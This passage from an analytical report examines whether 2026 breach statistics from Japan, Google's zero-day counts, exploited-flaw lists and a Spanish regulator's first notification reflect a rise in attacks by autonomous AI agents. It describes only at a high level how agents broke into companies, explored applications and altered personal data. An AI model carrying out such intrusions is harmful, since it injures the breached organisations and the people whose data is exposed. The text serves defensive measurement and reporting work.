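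The note has no column for AI. The link to AI comes from news coverage, such as *Double Trouble* (2026), which says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, without attributing the claim. There is direct evidence of AI use in a few attacks on Japan, such as the CyberStrikeAI operation of October. Even if its 16 known Japanese targets had all been breached and had reported it by October 16, they would account for only about 2% of the 830 reports.

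Unauthorised access also makes up a small share of the breaches reported to the regulator. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports 19,417 breaches of all kinds for the year to March 2026, down from 21,007 the year before. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 1,256 cases of unauthorised access in the same year, about 6% of that total, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same organisations.

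Reports of all kinds were already increasing before October. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) gives 6,101 for that quarter, about 1,250 (25.7%) more than the average of the previous four quarters. Reports of unauthorised access rose by only about 200, from an average of 314 a quarter to 514, so most of the extra reports concerned other kinds of breach. One possible reason for the increase is that companies had become more willing to report.

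The table also dates each case by its first report, not by the attack itself. *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (セカヤサAIブログ, 2026), a Japanese blog's running list of breaches, includes one at the file storage service Rakuten Drive that lasted from January 29 to September 17. If many companies checked their systems in early October after reading about other breaches, they could have found intrusions that were months old.

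### One attack, many reports

The main weakness of the Japanese count is that one attack can produce many reports. If somebody breaks into a contractor that holds other companies' customer data, the contractor and each affected client may report the same event. One attack on a contractor with hundreds of clients could therefore add hundreds of reports.

September's rate would have produced 162 reports, so the total of 830 is an excess of 668. On October 7, ransomware hit the cloud provider IDC Frontier and disrupted services at 495 companies and local governments, according to the blog's list. It is not known how many of them had to report a leak, and the PPC's table excludes government bodies. But if a third of the 495 filed reports in time to be counted, that attack would account for 165 reports, about a quarter of the excess.

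*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that on November 13 somebody broke into KARTE, a service run by Plaid, affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company reported the breach, this one attack would add more than two and a half times as many reports as the whole October surge did.

The same article cites a private count by MM Research Institute that evidently treats such cases differently, since it includes only 237 data breaches in all of Japan in November. Of these, 52 were at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. This suggests that attackers really did hit more suppliers, although the institute connects the attacks to AI only by noting that they came as AI was developing.

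The last column of the PPC's table shows that companies that didn't yet know how many people were affected filed 3–8% of first reports from April to August, but 24% in October. Some may have been clients waiting for a supplier to investigate. Others may have reported a suspected leak as a precaution, because the law covers possible leaks as well as confirmed ones. Either explanation would mean that the number of separate attacks rose less than the number of reports.

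An analyst who counted 830 reports as 830 intrusions would overestimate how many operators or agents were at work, and might conclude that only automation could explain the number. Fewer attacks would not make autonomous operations less likely, however, because an agent could have broken into one supplier as easily as a person could.

### Zero-days exploited each month

Google's monthly count of exploited zero-days is less exposed to this problem because it counts flaws, not victims. According to Otto, Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 in August.

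The Poisson model used for the honeypot counts shows how surprising August was. With an average of 11 a month, the chance of seeing 22 or more in a particular month is

*P(22 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(21)] ≈ 0.2%, where P(k) = e^(−11) 11^k / k!*

That figure is too small for a fair test, because August attracted attention only after it turned out to be high. Any month from January to August could have done so. The chance that the highest of the eight reaches 22 is

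*1 − (1 − 0.00225)^8 ≈ 1.8%*

The chance of about 2% is weaker evidence of a change than it would normally be, because the model assumes that zero-days arrive independently, and they do not. Attackers often need two or more flaws for one break-in, as they did with PaperCut in August, and researchers who investigate one attack may find several flaws at once. In the extreme case where zero-days always came in pairs, an average of 11 flaws a month would be 5.5 pairs, and 22 flaws would be 11 pairs. The chance of at least 11 pairs is about 2.5% in a given month, and about 18% in at least one of eight months. Real counts probably lie between the two models.

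The average of 11 is uncertain. A few months of data could not rule out a true rate of 12.5, which would make 22 or more incidents in any one month about four times as likely. The rate had also already risen from eight to 11, so an analyst should compare August with a rising trend, which makes 22 less surprising still.

More months of data would help more than a better model. If the counts for September, October and November were also near 22, neither pairing nor bad luck would be a plausible explanation.

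### Why a real rise does not identify its cause

The Poisson test only checks the count against a constant rate, so rejecting that hypothesis does not favour any particular alternative. As with the discovery of exploit_agent, better detection alone could explain the rise. If investigators began to find half of the zero-days in use instead of a quarter, the count would rise from 11 to 22 even if the number in use stayed the same.

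Some of August's zero-days had no reported connection to AI. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), a monthly summary from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, describes North Korea's Lazarus group sending fake job offers to people at defence companies and using a zero-day in Windows. The brief has a section on AI activity but does not mention AI in its account of the campaign. Lazarus could have used a model to find the flaw without anybody knowing, but the group had found zero-days before AI agents could.

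Zero-day counts also miss most of the autonomous operations found so far, because those operations used flaws that were already known. The AI-run PaperCut campaign added nothing to Google's count, because other attackers had already exploited the two flaws it used as zero-days.

### Lists of exploited flaws and the time to exploitation

In 2025, CISA added 245 flaws to its list of those known to be under attack, or about 20 a month, compared with 186 in 2024. The security company VulnCheck, which accepts a wider range of evidence, counted 884 newly exploited flaws that year. Switching from CISA's list to VulnCheck's would look like a surge in attacks, so an observer should follow one list over time.

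Both lists record a flaw once, however many victims it has. They also add old flaws when evidence of an attack turns up, so a flaw added in October may have been attacked long before. If the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 6%, doubling the number of published flaws would eventually double the number exploited, even if attackers behaved as before.

The time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack should respond more directly to AI, since agents can turn a fix into an attack within hours. But this delay was shrinking long before agents could do that. Mandiant's average, measured from the release of the fix, fell from 63 days for 2018–2019 to five days for 2023. No publicly reported autonomous intrusion dates from 2023 or earlier, so AI agents cannot have caused the fall.

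The average delay also combines attacks that began before the fix with attacks that began after it. If attackers exploit five flaws ten days before the fix and five others ten days after it, the average delay is zero. A larger share of zero-days would lower the average even if attackers had not become faster at exploiting flaws after a fix. VulnCheck instead reports the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication, which rose from about 24% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. Neither the average nor this share isolates attacks that rely on patch comparison. To study those, an analyst needs the median delay among flaws that attackers first exploited after the fix came out.

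### Other explanations for the rise

A flaw in one widely used product can produce many victims even if attackers have gained no new abilities. Such a flaw could explain a rise in breach reports, as an attack on one supplier could in Japan. A single flaw is a poor explanation for Google's August figure, because it adds only one to the count no matter how many people use the product.

New reporting duties can raise a count without any new attacks. Japan's duty has applied since April 2022, so it cannot explain a jump in October 2026. But on October 7, in the middle of the sixteen-day period, PPC's *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表（令和８年10月７日）* (2026) announced a public caution from the regulator about large leaks, which may have prompted some reports. Daily figures would show whether reports had already surged by then. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers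 of digital products to report exploited flaws within 24 hours. That duty may raise later counts of exploited flaws, but it came too late to affect the August count.

Defenders were finding far more flaws with AI during the same months. Horne said Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month. A flaw fixed before anyone attacks it is not an exploited zero-day, so this work does not directly raise Google's count, and may eventually lower it by leaving attackers fewer flaws to find. It can raise other counts, because more published fixes give attackers more material for patch comparison. Defenders who use AI to search their own logs will also discover more intrusions, including old ones.

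Floods of useless attack code, like the one that followed the PHP fixes of October 21, could also inflate counts of attacks from late October onwards, perhaps including incidents reported to the NCSC. Anyone who tried those exploits would have added failed attempts to the records of honeypots and intrusion sensors. These failed attempts cannot explain Japan's 830 reports, which had all arrived by October 16, or Google's August count.

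None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence. The NCSC and the FBI both describe specific frameworks in real incidents, and evidence from open attacker servers confirms that agents broke into companies during the same months. Autonomous operations therefore very likely increased in autumn 2026. The national totals add little to that conclusion and cannot show whether agents caused 5% or 50% of the rise.

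### A Spanish company's report of an AI agent

Data protection authorities would have much better figures on breaches caused by AI agents if companies said in their breach reports whether an agent was responsible. In September 2026, one Spanish company did so in a report to Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, which announced the case on its website in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first such notification the agency had received.

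According to TIC's en la Web's *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (2026), the attacker used an agent built on a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in and explored the application by itself. It then changed personal data and opened invoices. If this account is accurate and nobody approved each step, the breach was an autonomous cyber operation.

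The public cannot check whether the notification is accurate. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the model had been identified. More importantly, it is unclear how the company knew an AI agent was involved, since victims rarely have the attacker's prompts. The company may have recovered unusually good evidence, or it may only have inferred an agent from the speed of the requests, which would make the notification much weaker evidence.

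The first attack by an agent may also come before the "first notification" of one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to describe the nature of a breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, its likely consequences and the company's response, but not whether a person, a script or an agent chose the steps. A company that suspects an agent would have to volunteer this, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

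A simple calculation shows how many cases such a system can miss. Suppose that agents cause 50 breaches in a country. Companies discover half of them, recognise the agent in 10% of those, and mention it in 40% of the cases where they recognise it:

*50 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 1*

The authority would then receive its first notification after 50 breaches. The numbers are invented, but they show why a long period without notifications would be weak evidence that no such attacks were happening. The count could also grow without more attacks. If publicity about the first case led companies to recognise an agent three times as often, the authority would expect three notifications from 50 breaches.

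The AEPD's general assessment was close to the NCSC's. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable, but does not create new threats. A breach form that records only the technique would therefore put an agent's attack in the same category as a person's.

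### Questions that would make the counts more useful

Authorities could fix much of this by adding a few questions to the forms that companies already complete.

| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker get in through a supplier, and which one? | How many separate attacks lie behind the reports |
| When did the intrusion begin, and when did you discover it? | Whether attacks rose, or only discoveries |
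| How did the attacker get in, and was a fix already available? | Whether attackers are using new fixes faster |
| How far did the attacker get? | Whether failed attempts are inflating the total |
| What evidence of an AI agent did you find, if you looked? | How much weight a claim of AI involvement deserves |

The last question should offer five answers instead of yes or no: recovered prompts or agent files, traces of a named framework, behaviour that only suggests automation, no sign of an agent, and no investigation. Without the final option, companies that never looked would be counted with those that found nothing. The form should not ask whether a person approved the agent's steps, because victims can almost never see that.

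Even a good reporting form would depend on what each company can find out. An authority could get a better estimate by choosing 100 reported breaches at random and paying specialists to investigate them thoroughly. If 20 showed good evidence of an agent, the share among all reported breaches would probably be between 13% and 29%, or higher if the specialists missed some cases. Repeating this every quarter with the same methods would show whether the share was rising, which a total such as Japan's 830 cannot show.
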